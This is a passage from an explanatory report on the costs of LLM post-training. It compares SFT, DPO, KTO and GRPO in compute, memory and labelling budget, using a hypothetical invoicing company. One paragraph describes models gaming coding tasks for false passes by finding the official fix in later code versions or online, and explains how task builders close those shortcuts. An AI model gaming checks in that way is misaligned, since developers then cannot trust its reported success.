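Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, tested how far selecting examples by quality can shrink these large datasets. They had a 70-billion-parameter model rate every example in the Tülu 3 dataset and in SmolTalk, which has about 1.1 million examples and more long conversations than Tülu 3. They combined the best examples from both into TuluTalk, which has 14% fewer examples than Tülu 3 and 27% fewer than SmolTalk. Models trained on TuluTalk matched or exceeded those trained on either original dataset on key benchmarks.

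That reduction is useful but still leaves about 800,000 examples. A smaller experiment shows a risk of choosing by quality alone. The researchers took samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset and kept the 80,000 with the best ratings. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on this selection did better overall than one trained on the Tülu sample but worse than one trained on the SmolTalk sample. It also scored more than two points below the Tülu-trained model at following precise instructions, and well below it at programming. Their final recipe selects for a range of tasks as well as for quality.

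The invoicing company could make the same mistake by keeping only the best-written replies. Employees tend to answer questions about rare billing problems in a hurry, so the company might lose most of its examples of them.

#### When a small set makes a model worse

Training on a small dataset can damage an ability the model already has. Before any training, Qwen-2.5-7B was much better at summarising than the other two models Banerjee and colleagues used. Training on human preference data first lowered its win rate, and the model needed about 6,000 pairs to recover.

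| Human pairs | Estimated cost | Qwen's summarisation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 41% |
| 76 | $100 | 33% |
| 230 | $300 | 20% |
| 769 | $1,000 | 28% |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 31% |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 42% |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 53% |

The decline didn't occur with Olmo or Llama, but they could hardly summarise before training, so their summarising could hardly get worse. Synthetic data had improved Qwen beyond its 12,000-pair result at a cost of a few hundred dollars.

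No single minimum applies to every model and task. Raghavendra and colleagues found that with fewer than 1,000 records, spending the whole budget on demonstrations worked better than splitting it between demonstrations and preference pairs. A company with a few hundred examples should score the model before training, then again after training on a quarter, half and all of the data. If the score is still rising when all the data is used, more examples will probably help. If the score falls below where it started, the company will find that out before paying for thousands more examples.

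### Building a task once and using it many times

A computer can run the two tests for the discount function in a fraction of a second, at almost no cost. Generating 1,000 repairs of 500 tokens each would cost four cents at $0.08 per million output tokens, the price Banerjee and colleagues used for a model with 8 billion parameters. Most of the expense comes before training, when people write the task and make sure its check can be trusted.

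Tasks usually cost $200 to $2,000. Complex software tasks can cost far more, though one of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a price of $20,000 was rare. Environments cost extra. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of copied websites, and another interviewee said a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs about $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use.

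Much of this money is spent on preventing false passes. A model asked to repair a program may find the official repair in a later version of the same code, or search for it online. The people who build tasks have to find and close such shortcuts, usually over many attempts. They may also ask another person to solve the task without seeing the answer, to prove that it is possible. Interviewees found it harder to manage experts and control quality than to find experts.

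Long tasks also cost more to attempt. According to an estimate on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, a long attempt at a hard software task costs $0.10 to $1, with 100 to 1,000 attempts per task. One reader thought the total was 10 to 100 times too low.

Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives a higher figure of $1.50 per attempt, based on 100,000 tokens at $15 per million. Mechanize expected computing costs to reach a few thousand dollars per task within a year, and argues that developers should therefore pay for better tasks. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning holds wherever computing costs this much per task. A developer that spends $2,000 on attempts at a faulty $200 task loses ten times as much on computing as on the task.

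#### How one problem gives many training signals

SFT trains on the same text each time it returns to a demonstration, whereas GRPO has the model write new answers each time it returns to a problem, and the check scores each one. If training visits the discount function 100 times and samples eight repairs each time, it produces 800 scored answers from one function and two tests.

The model's answers also change as it improves. Early repairs might fail because they still subtract the percentage as if it were a dollar amount, while later ones might handle the discount correctly but crash on an empty list. The same tests catch both errors, so nobody has to write a new record for the second one. A $1,000 task that supplies 1,000 scored answers costs $1 per answer, about the price of a cheap human comparison.

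Training on a group of attempts at the same problem works only when some attempts pass and others fail. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model passes 2% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 15% with eight attempts, 73% with 64 and 92% with 128. A larger group can make a hard problem usable, but it takes more compute.

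Developers may drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Some tasks that the model always fails at first are worth keeping, because training on easier tasks can teach it to solve them.

#### Training on a single problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) studied the extreme case of this reuse, training with a single problem. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved a model's reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. Training on one problem that the researchers constructed to combine several subjects and skills worked better than training on any single existing problem or on larger datasets.

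A mathematics problem contains no chemistry, so the model must have learned the chemistry it used before training on the problem. Repeated practice presumably made it better at applying what it had already learned, which is close to LIMA's claim about example answers. The finding also depends on choosing or constructing the right problem, which takes additional work.

Commercial experience suggests otherwise. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but transfer less well to other abilities, and other interviewees wanted many related tasks of varying difficulty. The two views may be compatible, because the study used reasoning benchmarks while these companies want models to operate software and finish office work.

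The invoicing company's needs are closer to the second kind. Practice on the discount function might make its model more careful with percentages, but it couldn't teach the model how the company's software stores a credit note or which tax codes the software accepts. Neither appears in the task, and the pre-training data is unlikely to have included them.

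## Counting the compute: training passes, sampled answers and memory

Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 short stored answers with SFT, KTO or DPO takes roughly 7 to 75 minutes on one modern GPU and costs no more than a few dollars. GRPO on 10,000 prompts with long answers takes roughly 16 to 62 hours, mainly because the model has to write far more tokens and then learn from them.

### Operations per token

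A language model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes, because it multiplies a number by nearly every parameter and adds each result to a running sum. Training follows this forward pass with a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The backward pass takes about 4N operations, because it computes one set of derivatives for the parameters and another for the signals between the network's layers. Training on a token therefore takes about 6N operations.

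For a 7-billion-parameter model, this means 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations to process a token and 4.2 × 10¹⁰ to train on it. The rule leaves out the operations that compare each token with all the earlier ones, so it underestimates the compute needed for very long answers. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, N is the number of parameters used per token.

Each training method needs a different combination of these passes:

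| Method | Passes | Operations per token position |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The policy trains on the answer (6N) | 6N |
| KTO | The policy trains on the answer (6N), the reference model reads it (2N), and both read a mismatched answer (4N) | 12N |
| DPO | The policy trains on two answers (12N), and the reference model reads both (4N) | 16N |
| GRPO | The policy writes the answer (2N), reads it again (2N) and trains on it (6N) | 10N for each rollout |

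KTO uses the mismatched answer to estimate its reference point. Without that estimate, compute falls to 8N per record. Splitting a DPO pair into two KTO records raises the compute for that pair from 16N to 24N.

DPO's reference model never changes, so a developer can calculate its probabilities once and store them. Over three passes through the data, this lowers the average compute from 16N to about 13N.

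GRPO runs each rollout through the policy again because the update needs the probability the policy gave each token. Inference software computes slightly different probabilities from training software, so developers usually recalculate them. A KL penalty would add another 2N for the reference model.

### The cost of 10,000 prompts

Suppose the invoicing company's stored answers are 400 tokens long, and GRPO samples eight rollouts of 4,000 tokens for each prompt. An H100, an Nvidia GPU used in several of the studies below, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Real programs achieve only a fraction of that, called their utilization. A well-tuned training run can reach about 40%, while a figure of 10% allows for the GPU spending a lot of time waiting. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the cloud price of one type of H100 in April 2026 as $2.69 an hour.

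| Method | Operations per prompt | 10,000 prompts at 40% | 10,000 prompts at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 7 minutes, $0.31 | 28 minutes, $1.26 |
| KTO | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 14 minutes, $0.63 | 56 minutes, $2.51 |
| DPO | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 19 minutes, $0.84 | 75 minutes, $3.35 |
| GRPO | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 16 hours, $42 | 62 hours, $167 |

GRPO takes about 130 times as many operations as SFT in this example because it processes 80 times as many tokens and uses 1.67 times as many operations on each. If the rollouts were also 400 tokens long, GRPO would take 13 times as many operations as SFT.

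These GRPO figures are for an automatic check that takes little compute. An AI judge has to read every rollout, which takes 2N operations per token, where N is the judge's number of parameters. A judge with 72 billion parameters, as in the checklist study, would use about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, twice as many as the 7-billion-parameter policy uses for writing, rereading and training combined.

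### Why writing answers is slow

A model can read all the tokens of a stored answer at once, but it must write a new answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the GPU fetches the model's parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, which an H100 needs about 4 milliseconds to fetch. The GPU could perform about 4 × 10¹² operations in that time, but writing one token takes only 1.4 × 10¹⁰, about 0.3% as many.

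Writing many answers at once uses the GPU better, because they can all share one fetch. But the GPU also has to store intermediate results for every token of each unfinished answer. For the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, these take about half a megabyte per token, or 2 gigabytes for a 4,000-token answer. An 80-gigabyte GPU that also holds the model therefore has room for about 30 such answers, although many newer models store less per token. Answers also vary in length, so much of the GPU may be idle while the longest one finishes.

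If training and rereading ran at 40% utilization and writing ran at 2%, writing would take 62 of the 75 hours needed for the 10,000 prompts, even though it accounts for only a fifth of GRPO's operations.

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports operation counts and GPU time for an experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. By those figures, generating rollouts used about 0.7% of the H100's peak speed, while SFT used about 7%. The rollouts also involved a simulated household, so the simulator may have taken some of that time.

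Developers can reduce the waiting by generating answers and training at the same time on separate GPUs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this. In one, the model writes a large batch of answers before several training updates. In the other, it writes continuously and switches to the newest parameters even in the middle of an answer. Final performance was similar, but continuous generation needed less compute because the GPUs were idle less. Its disadvantage is that a single answer can come from several versions of the policy.

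### Models in memory

Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common setup needs 16 bytes for each parameter: 2 for the parameter itself, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages that help set the size of each update. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 112 gigabytes during training, compared with 14 gigabytes when frozen. The table shows the minimum memory for each method when every model has 7 billion parameters, excluding memory for intermediate results.

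| Method | Models in training | Other copies | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| DPO or KTO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with an automatic check | Policy | A copy for writing answers, plus a reference model if there is a KL penalty | 126–140 GB |
| PPO with a reward model | Policy and value model | A copy for writing answers, a reference model and a reward model | 266 GB |

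PPO's value model predicts the final reward while an answer is still incomplete. In actor-critic methods like PPO, which combine a policy with a value model, the value model makes the policy's updates less noisy (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*). GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of sampled answers, so it needs no value model.

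GRPO's advantage over PPO is in memory more than in operations. With a reference model and a reward model, GRPO takes about 14N operations per token and PPO takes 22N, because PPO also runs (2N) and trains (6N) a value model. But PPO can learn from a single rollout per prompt, while GRPO needs a group. Eight GRPO rollouts therefore take 112N operations per token position, about five times as many as one PPO rollout of the same length.

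None of these setups fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. A developer can divide the models among several GPUs or use LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. With LoRA, a 7-billion-parameter policy needs little more than 14 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results. Switching off the added parameters restores the original model, so DPO needs no separate reference copy. LoRA saves less compute than memory because the backward pass still goes through the frozen layers. Compute per training token falls only from 6N to about 4N.

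Memory can limit which methods a small team can use. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with SFT and preference methods on one H100 each, using LoRA for the largest. The reinforcement learning runs needed two GPUs, so Li tested it only on the two smaller sizes, 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

### What measured runs cost

The estimates above are close to measured costs for training on stored answers. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) timed their training runs and applied current cloud prices. Training on one example cost from $0.00002 for SFT on a model with 1 billion parameters to $0.0003 for DPO on one with 8 billion. The table above gives $0.00008 to $0.0003 for a DPO pair at 7 billion parameters. The match is rough because the researchers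 used LoRA and a different GPU.

Li's measurements show how far operation counts can underestimate the GPU time reinforcement learning needs. Li tested a version of GRPO with four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. With rollouts as long as the SFT answers, it should take about 6.7 times as many operations as SFT. At 1.5 billion parameters, it took about six times as long as SFT on twice as many GPUs, or about 12 times as many GPU-hours. At 0.5 billion, it used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and did slightly worse than the best of them.

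Reinforcement learning is still inexpensive in absolute terms for small models and short answers. Li's whole study, with about 240 training runs, took 235 H100-hours and cost about $705.

#### Extra teacher data compared with GRPO

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* gives the most useful compute comparison because both methods had to reach the same accuracy. The test was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The student, a 3-billion-parameter model, searched for the articles and then answered. It had already learned from 1,000 complete demonstrations by a much larger teacher model.

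The researchers then collected more data to address SFT's distribution shift, where a model makes a mistake that its examples never cover. The student attempted each of the 1,000 questions three times. The researchers picked a random point in each attempt and had the teacher take the next step from there. They then trained a fresh copy of the student on both the demonstrations and these corrections.

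This raised accuracy to 50.4% and took 0.37 hours (22 minutes) on a machine with eight H100s. SFT took 15 of those minutes and the student's attempts took about 4.5. The teacher's help cost $0.67, which the researchers converted into two minutes of machine time at $20 an hour.

GRPO started from the same student, sampled eight rollouts per question and rewarded exactly correct answers. It first exceeded 50.4% after 1.67 hours on the same kind of machine, and a variant called Dr. GRPO took 2.09 hours. At $20 an hour, the teacher data cost about $7, GRPO $33 and Dr. GRPO $42. At the first test after 0.37 hours of training, GRPO's accuracy had risen by less than one percentage point.

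The researchers ran each reinforcement learning method only once and tested it every four updates, so the exact ratio is uncertain. The comparison also stops at a modest target, so it can't show which method would reach higher accuracy with more compute. It also depends on having a good teacher, and a company whose model already outperforms every available teacher on its task would have no teacher to correct it.

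For companies that do have a teacher, the study also compared paying it to continue for different numbers of steps with paying for additional complete demonstrations. On HotpotQA, letting the teacher continue for two steps gave accuracy half a point higher than the best set of demonstrations and cost 20% less. On a set of command-line tasks, three steps scored 5.4 points higher and cost 83% less, although the margin of error on the improvement ran from 0.4 to 10.4 points. In a simulated household, short continuations weren't clearly better than more demonstrations, but having the teacher finish the task gave similar accuracy to the best demonstrations for 5% less.

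### One score for a long answer

GRPO needs so many rollouts partly because a pass-or-fail check provides very little information about each one. Information theory measures the information in a result by how uncertain it was beforehand. If a model passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is one bit, when passing and failing are equally likely. If the model passes 5% of the time, the average falls to 0.29 bits. Eight rollouts of 4,000 tokens can therefore provide at most eight bits for 32,000 tokens of writing. An example answer provides a target for every token, although much of that information concerns wording, which may not matter.

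The score also applies to the whole answer. If a repair to the discount function fails because of one wrong formula, GRPO also makes the correct plan in that answer less likely. Training has to average over many rollouts before it can separate the correct plan from the wrong formula.

#### A teacher's score for every token

On-policy distillation gives the student a score for each token. The student writes a rollout, and a teacher model reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In the version that *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* tested, the advantage of a token $a$ after the preceding text $h$ is

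$$A(a,h) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(a \mid h) - \log \pi_\theta(a \mid h)$$

If the student and the teacher both give a token in the plan a probability of 0.9, the token's advantage is zero and training leaves the plan alone. If the student gives the token that starts the wrong formula a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token's advantage is −4.1 and training changes the formula.

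Each token takes 10N operations for the student, as in GRPO, plus 2N for the teacher, where N is each model's own size. An answer now counts as good if the teacher would be likely to write it, whether or not it passes the tests. The method also needs the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

A denser signal didn't guarantee a better result in this study. A student model with 0.6 billion parameters was trained on household tasks, such as finding and heating a sandwich, using a teacher with 8 billion. On-policy distillation raised the student's success rate in unfamiliar homes from 71.5% to at most 72.9%, using 9.9 H100-hours. SFT on demonstrations and three-step teacher continuations reached 77.2% with 0.67 H100-hours.

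On-policy distillation took 15 times as many GPU-hours as SFT but only about twice as many operations. The researchers attribute the difference to idle GPUs. On-policy distillation has to wait for new rollouts before every update, while the SFT pipeline collects all its data first and then trains without stopping. Each method had only one run, and distillation made just 96 small updates, so different settings might have narrowed the gap in success rates.

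### Reinforcement learning at larger scale

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training the reasoning model R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Creating SFT data took another 5,000 GPU-hours, and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost was $294,000. This excludes pre-training the base model and earlier experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model.

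Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for its earlier reasoning model o1, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. These multiples don't show what share of total training compute went to reinforcement learning. But if a developer repeated R1-Zero's run with ten times the compute and the same pre-trained model, reinforcement learning would account for about 27% of the compute used in the two stages combined.

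#### Predicting the return on more compute

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study what developers get for this spending. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts for each. They measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, and fitted the curve

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

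Here $R_0$ is the fitted starting pass rate, $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

When $B$ is 2, close to the value for the researchers' best recipe, doubling the compute from $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ raises the model from 50% to 80% of its possible gain. A second doubling raises it to 94%, and a third to 98%. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

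Some choices changed the ceiling, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. There was a small mismatch between the software that writes answers and the software that trains the model. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely in both reduced it and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, although the same fix made little difference for this model once the other improvements were in place. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a recipe that looks best in a short trial can be worse in a long run.

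Model size mattered too. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute.

The existence of a ceiling is less certain than the short-range predictions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted its training results with both a similar S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the observed range well, but the straight line has no ceiling. GPU-hours per update also rose during training as the model's answers grew longer, so a developer who estimates the total by multiplying the GPU-hours of the first few updates will get too low a figure.

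The compute used in training runs on small models varies widely. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* lists a training time of 3,800 hours on A100 GPUs for DeepScaleR, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, at a cost of about $4,500. Training for another project, Open-RS3, reportedly took only 96 hours on the less powerful A40.

### When compute costs more than labels

Wang and colleagues conclude that annotation accounts for most of the cost of post-training. Human labels cost far more than compute when the answers are already stored. If a comparison costs $1 and one DPO pass over it costs $0.0003, the company would have to train on the pair about 3,000 times before compute cost as much as the label. Even a synthetic label at a tenth of a cent costs more than one DPO pass.

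GRPO can reverse this. In the 7-billion-parameter example, each visit to a prompt costs between 0.4 and 1.7 cents, which is more than a synthetic label costs. If a model also writes the tests for the company's coding tasks, at a few cents each, compute becomes the larger expense after a few visits to each task.

Tasks written by people, by contrast, can cost far more than the compute used to train on them. Suppose the company pays $200 each for 200 tasks and training visits each task 100 times. The tasks cost $40,000 and the compute costs between $84 and $335. A single task would need at least 12,000 visits before its compute cost exceeded the $200 paid for it.

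The two costs are much closer for large models and long tasks. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If a similar model processed 100,000 tokens in one attempt, GRPO would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or $0.28 at 10% utilization. A thousand attempts at one task would cost about $280, more than the price of the cheapest tasks on the market. The true cost would be higher, because the 2N rule leaves out more of the work as answers get longer.

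Failed and exploratory runs add to the compute bill because each one costs the full amount again, even though it reuses the same labels. Wang and colleagues leave this expense out of their budget, although their study needed hundreds to thousands of training runs. If the company tried 20 settings for GRPO on its 200 tasks, compute would cost between about $1,700 and $6,700. That is less than the $40,000 for human-written tasks, but it could be many times the cost of tests written by a model.

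## Dividing a fixed budget between training stages

Developers usually train a model in stages, most often SFT, then preference pairs, then reinforcement learning. A company with a fixed labelling budget must therefore divide it between demonstrations and comparisons. For a single task, the best evidence supports spending the whole budget on demonstrations if it covers fewer than 1,000 records. If it covers more than a few thousand, spending about a quarter on SFT is safe, and the exact share matters less than including some SFT.

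### What each stage needs from the one before

SFT can start from a pre-trained model, because the examples supply the wanted text whether or not the model would have written it.

DPO depends more on its starting point. It reweights the reference model's answers, so an answer that the reference model almost never gives needs very strong evidence in its favour to become likely. The model also learns only from what differs between the chosen and rejected answers in each pair.

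GRPO gets no training signal from a group of attempts that all fail. If SFT raises the model's success rate on the invoicing company's faulty programs from 1% to 10%, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one working repair rises from 8% to 57%.

The order of training stages after SFT isn't settled. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses checkpoints from Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model that went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage.

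### Demonstrations or comparisons

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra et al., February 2025) simulated a developer who starts with no labels and can buy between 100 and 20,000 records for one task. The study included more than 1,000 training runs, most of them on Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B, across four tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful conversation, following precise instructions and school mathematics. At each budget, SFT received 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the records, and DPO received the rest. The study first measured budgets in records rather than dollars, which treats an SFT demonstration and a DPO preference pair as equally expensive.

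Below 1,000 records, SFT alone did best. With more data, spending a larger share on preference pairs gave better results, as long as some of the budget still went to SFT. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 records with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT, so a poor split could waste most of the data. Replacing DPO with KTO produced a similar pattern. In mathematics, though, even the best split did only modestly better than SFT alone.

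#### The cold-start effect

Raghavendra and colleagues found that leaving out SFT altogether worked badly. When they ran DPO directly on pre-trained models, the smaller ones showed little or no improvement on any task. Larger models eventually got better at summarising and following instructions, but improved only modestly at mathematics. They call this the cold-start problem.

Researchers tested the effect of SFT by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 records, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. A small number of demonstrations greatly improved performance in mathematics, while instruction following improved more gradually. They reported a 15–20% improvement on GSM8K when less than a tenth of the budget went to SFT.

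In one test question, a shopper chooses between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33, the other costs twice as much, and together they cost $5 less than the boots. The correct price for the boots is $104.

| Training | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | States $200 with no working |
| 10,000 pairs | Writes numbered steps, then repeats one meaningless line without reaching an answer |
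| 1,000 demonstrations | Sets out the steps correctly but subtracts the $5, giving $94 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Sets out the steps correctly and gives $104 |

This is one question, chosen as an illustration, but the lengths of 50 answers are consistent with it. The training solutions averaged 457 characters, answers from the model trained on both kinds of data averaged 446, and answers from the model trained only on pairs averaged 568.

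The reference model explains much of the effect. Without SFT, the reference is the pre-trained model, which often gives a bare answer even when the prompt asks for steps. DPO can make even rare worked answers more common if the data compare them with bare ones. The mathematics pairs probably contained few such comparisons, because both answers in each pair came from a Llama model that had already learned the step-by-step format from 1,000 demonstrations. Comparing two worked solutions trains the policy to favour the better one, but does little to make it start showing its working. After SFT, the reference model already writes worked solutions, so the same comparisons apply to the kind of answers it gives.

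Raghavendra and colleagues offer a related explanation, that DPO penalises the large move away from the pre-trained model's style. When they tested this by lowering β, which weakens the penalty, mathematics scores rose slightly, so a weaker penalty helps but does not replace demonstrations.

Part of the benefit of SFT may have come from a better teacher model. GPT-4o wrote the mathematics demonstrations, and the researchers kept only those with correct final answers. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers in the preference pairs. A company whose employees write both the demonstrations and the preference pairs might see a smaller gap.

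#### When a demonstration costs more than a pair

Raghavendra and colleagues then measured the budget in money instead of number of records. Using the 8-billion-parameter Llama on mathematics and instruction following, they varied the price of a demonstration from one fifth to ten times that of a comparison pair. Spending heavily on demonstrations for SFT was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs. Otherwise, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then spend mostly on pairs.

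The price ratio determines how many demonstrations a developer gives up for each preference pair. If a demonstration costs $5 and a pair costs $1, moving $100 from SFT to preference data exchanges 20 demonstrations for 100 pairs. At equal prices the exchange is one for one, and even then the results with larger budgets favoured pairs.

### How precise the split has to be

Wang and colleagues returned to the problem in September 2026 with the same four tasks and mostly the same datasets. They asked which splits come close enough to the best one. If $r$ is the share of the budget for SFT, $P(r)$ is the trained model's score and ε is the tolerance, the near-optimal region is

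$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \big\{\, r \in [0,1] : P(r) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\max_{r'} P(r') \,\big\}$$

Suppose a model scores 62, 77, 80, 74 and 69 with SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. With a tolerance of 10%, a score must be within 10% of the best score, or at least 72, so the acceptable region runs from 25% to 75% and covers half of the possible splits. With a tolerance of 5%, the minimum score rises to 76 and the region shrinks to between 25% and 50%.

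The researchers trained Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters on up to 15,000 records per task. Their main analysis covers budgets of at least 5,000 records, because the ranking of splits fluctuated at smaller budgets. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the region at 10% tolerance covered 55% to 75% of the possible splits on most tasks. With GRPO in place of DPO, the Llama results showed the same general pattern but were noisier. The researchers trained the 14-billion-parameter model only with SFT and DPO, and on only two of the tasks.

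#### Using a small model to choose the split

The single best split sometimes changed with the size of the model. The near-optimal region moved less, so Wang and colleagues propose finding it with a small model:

1. Train the smallest model in the family with SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, each time at the full intended budget.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5% and 10%.
3. Find the lowest and highest shares that meet it, and train the larger model with the share halfway between them.

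For the imaginary scores above, this gives 50% at the wider tolerance and 37.5% at the narrower one.

The researchers checked the procedure against their existing runs with Llama and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The recommended share fell inside the larger model's near-optimal region in 94.3% of cases at 5% tolerance and 97.1% at 10%. They also compared the small model's shares with a fixed 50/50 split in three combinations of task and model family. At 5% tolerance, the small model's shares were near-optimal 90% to 95% of the time, compared with 20% to 60% for the fixed split. At 10%, the fixed split was near-optimal 70% to 100% of the time, so the search is most useful to developers with strict requirements.

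The search takes little compute. Five runs of 10,000 records each on a 1-billion-parameter model took about 100 GPU-minutes and cost roughly $2, about the same as one run on an 8-billion-parameter model.

Labels are a bigger obstacle, because trying both 0% and 100% SFT at the full budget requires spending that budget twice, once on preference pairs and once on demonstrations. A company with $5,000 would have to buy $10,000 of labels to find out how to divide the $5,000. Wang and colleagues used existing datasets, so they did not have to buy labels. The procedure suits developers who already have plenty of both kinds of data. Others might run the small-model search on cheap synthetic data, but nobody has shown that the resulting split would also suit human data.

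#### What the tolerance allows

A 10% tolerance is generous because it applies to the whole score, not just the improvement from training. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored about 2.0 on the helpfulness measure, and with a larger budget it reached about 2.3. Ten per cent below 2.3 is 2.07, so a split could lose most of the improvement and still count as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a wide near-optimal region in this case may partly reflect how little any split improved the model.

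This also helps reconcile their result with the fourfold reduction in data that Raghavendra and colleagues reported. Scores rise slowly at larger budgets, so a developer may need several times as much data to make up for a split that lowers the score by only a few points.

The two studies also measured some tasks differently. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each summary with a reference, while Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording overlaps with a reference text. Overlap may miss some of the qualities that preference pairs improve, which would make different splits look more alike.

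The recommendations apply to narrow tasks. In both studies the training data closely resembled the test, with models trained on school mathematics problems and then tested on school mathematics. A general assistant must handle requests unlike anything in its training set, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether their regions hold in that case.

Their main budget also leaves out compute. In a separate test, they divided GPU time instead, with a DPO record taking about twice as long as an SFT record. For Llama models on mathematics, the near-optimal range shrank to a single tested split at 1 billion parameters, even with a 10% tolerance. At 8 billion, it covered a quarter of the possible splits. There is much less room for error in choosing a split when GPU time is the main constraint.

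### Spending $5,000

Suppose the invoicing company pays $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison, both within the range of published estimates for human work.

| Money for SFT | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | SFT share of all records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | about 6,700 | 7% |
| 25% | 1,250 | about 5,600 | 18% |
| 50% | 2,500 | about 3,700 | 40% |
| 100% | 5,000 | 0 | 100% |

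All four rows have well over 1,000 records, the point at which Raghavendra and colleagues found that preference data becomes worth including. Their cold-start experiment, which combined 1,000 demonstrations with 9,000 preference pairs, supports the 10% row most directly, but the company would have only half as many demonstrations. That may be enough for refund replies, where a pre-trained model already writes in nearly the right style. It is riskier for program repairs in a format the model rarely writes on its own.

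Wang and colleagues provide less support for spending 10% on SFT, because they tested no share between zero and 12.5%. The lowest nonzero share was 25% in their main experiments and 12.5% in a finer check on two tasks. They left out the no-SFT option when they varied the prices because it consistently did worse than the others.

The 25% row is safer. Compared with the 10% row, it gives the company two and a half times as many demonstrations and about a sixth fewer pairs. A 25% share did well in both studies, although their main experiments measured the share in records rather than money. Here, a quarter of the records would be about 1,660 demonstrations, alongside 4,980 pairs, and the demonstrations would take a third of the money. The near-optimal regions are wide, so the difference between a quarter and a third of the budget is unlikely to matter much.

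The company can decide how to split the budget as it goes. It can buy 500 demonstrations, run SFT, and check whether the model reliably answers in the right format. If it does, the company can spend the rest of the money on preference pairs. If not, it can buy another 750 demonstrations first. Running SFT before collecting pairs also lets the employees compare answers from the model that DPO will train.

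With only $800, the company should buy only demonstrations. If synthetic pairs cost one or two cents each, a demonstration would cost 50 to 100 times as much as a pair, which is far outside the ratios that either study tested. A few hundred dollars would then buy more than 10,000 pairs and leave most of the budget for demonstrations.

### An open pipeline with all three stages

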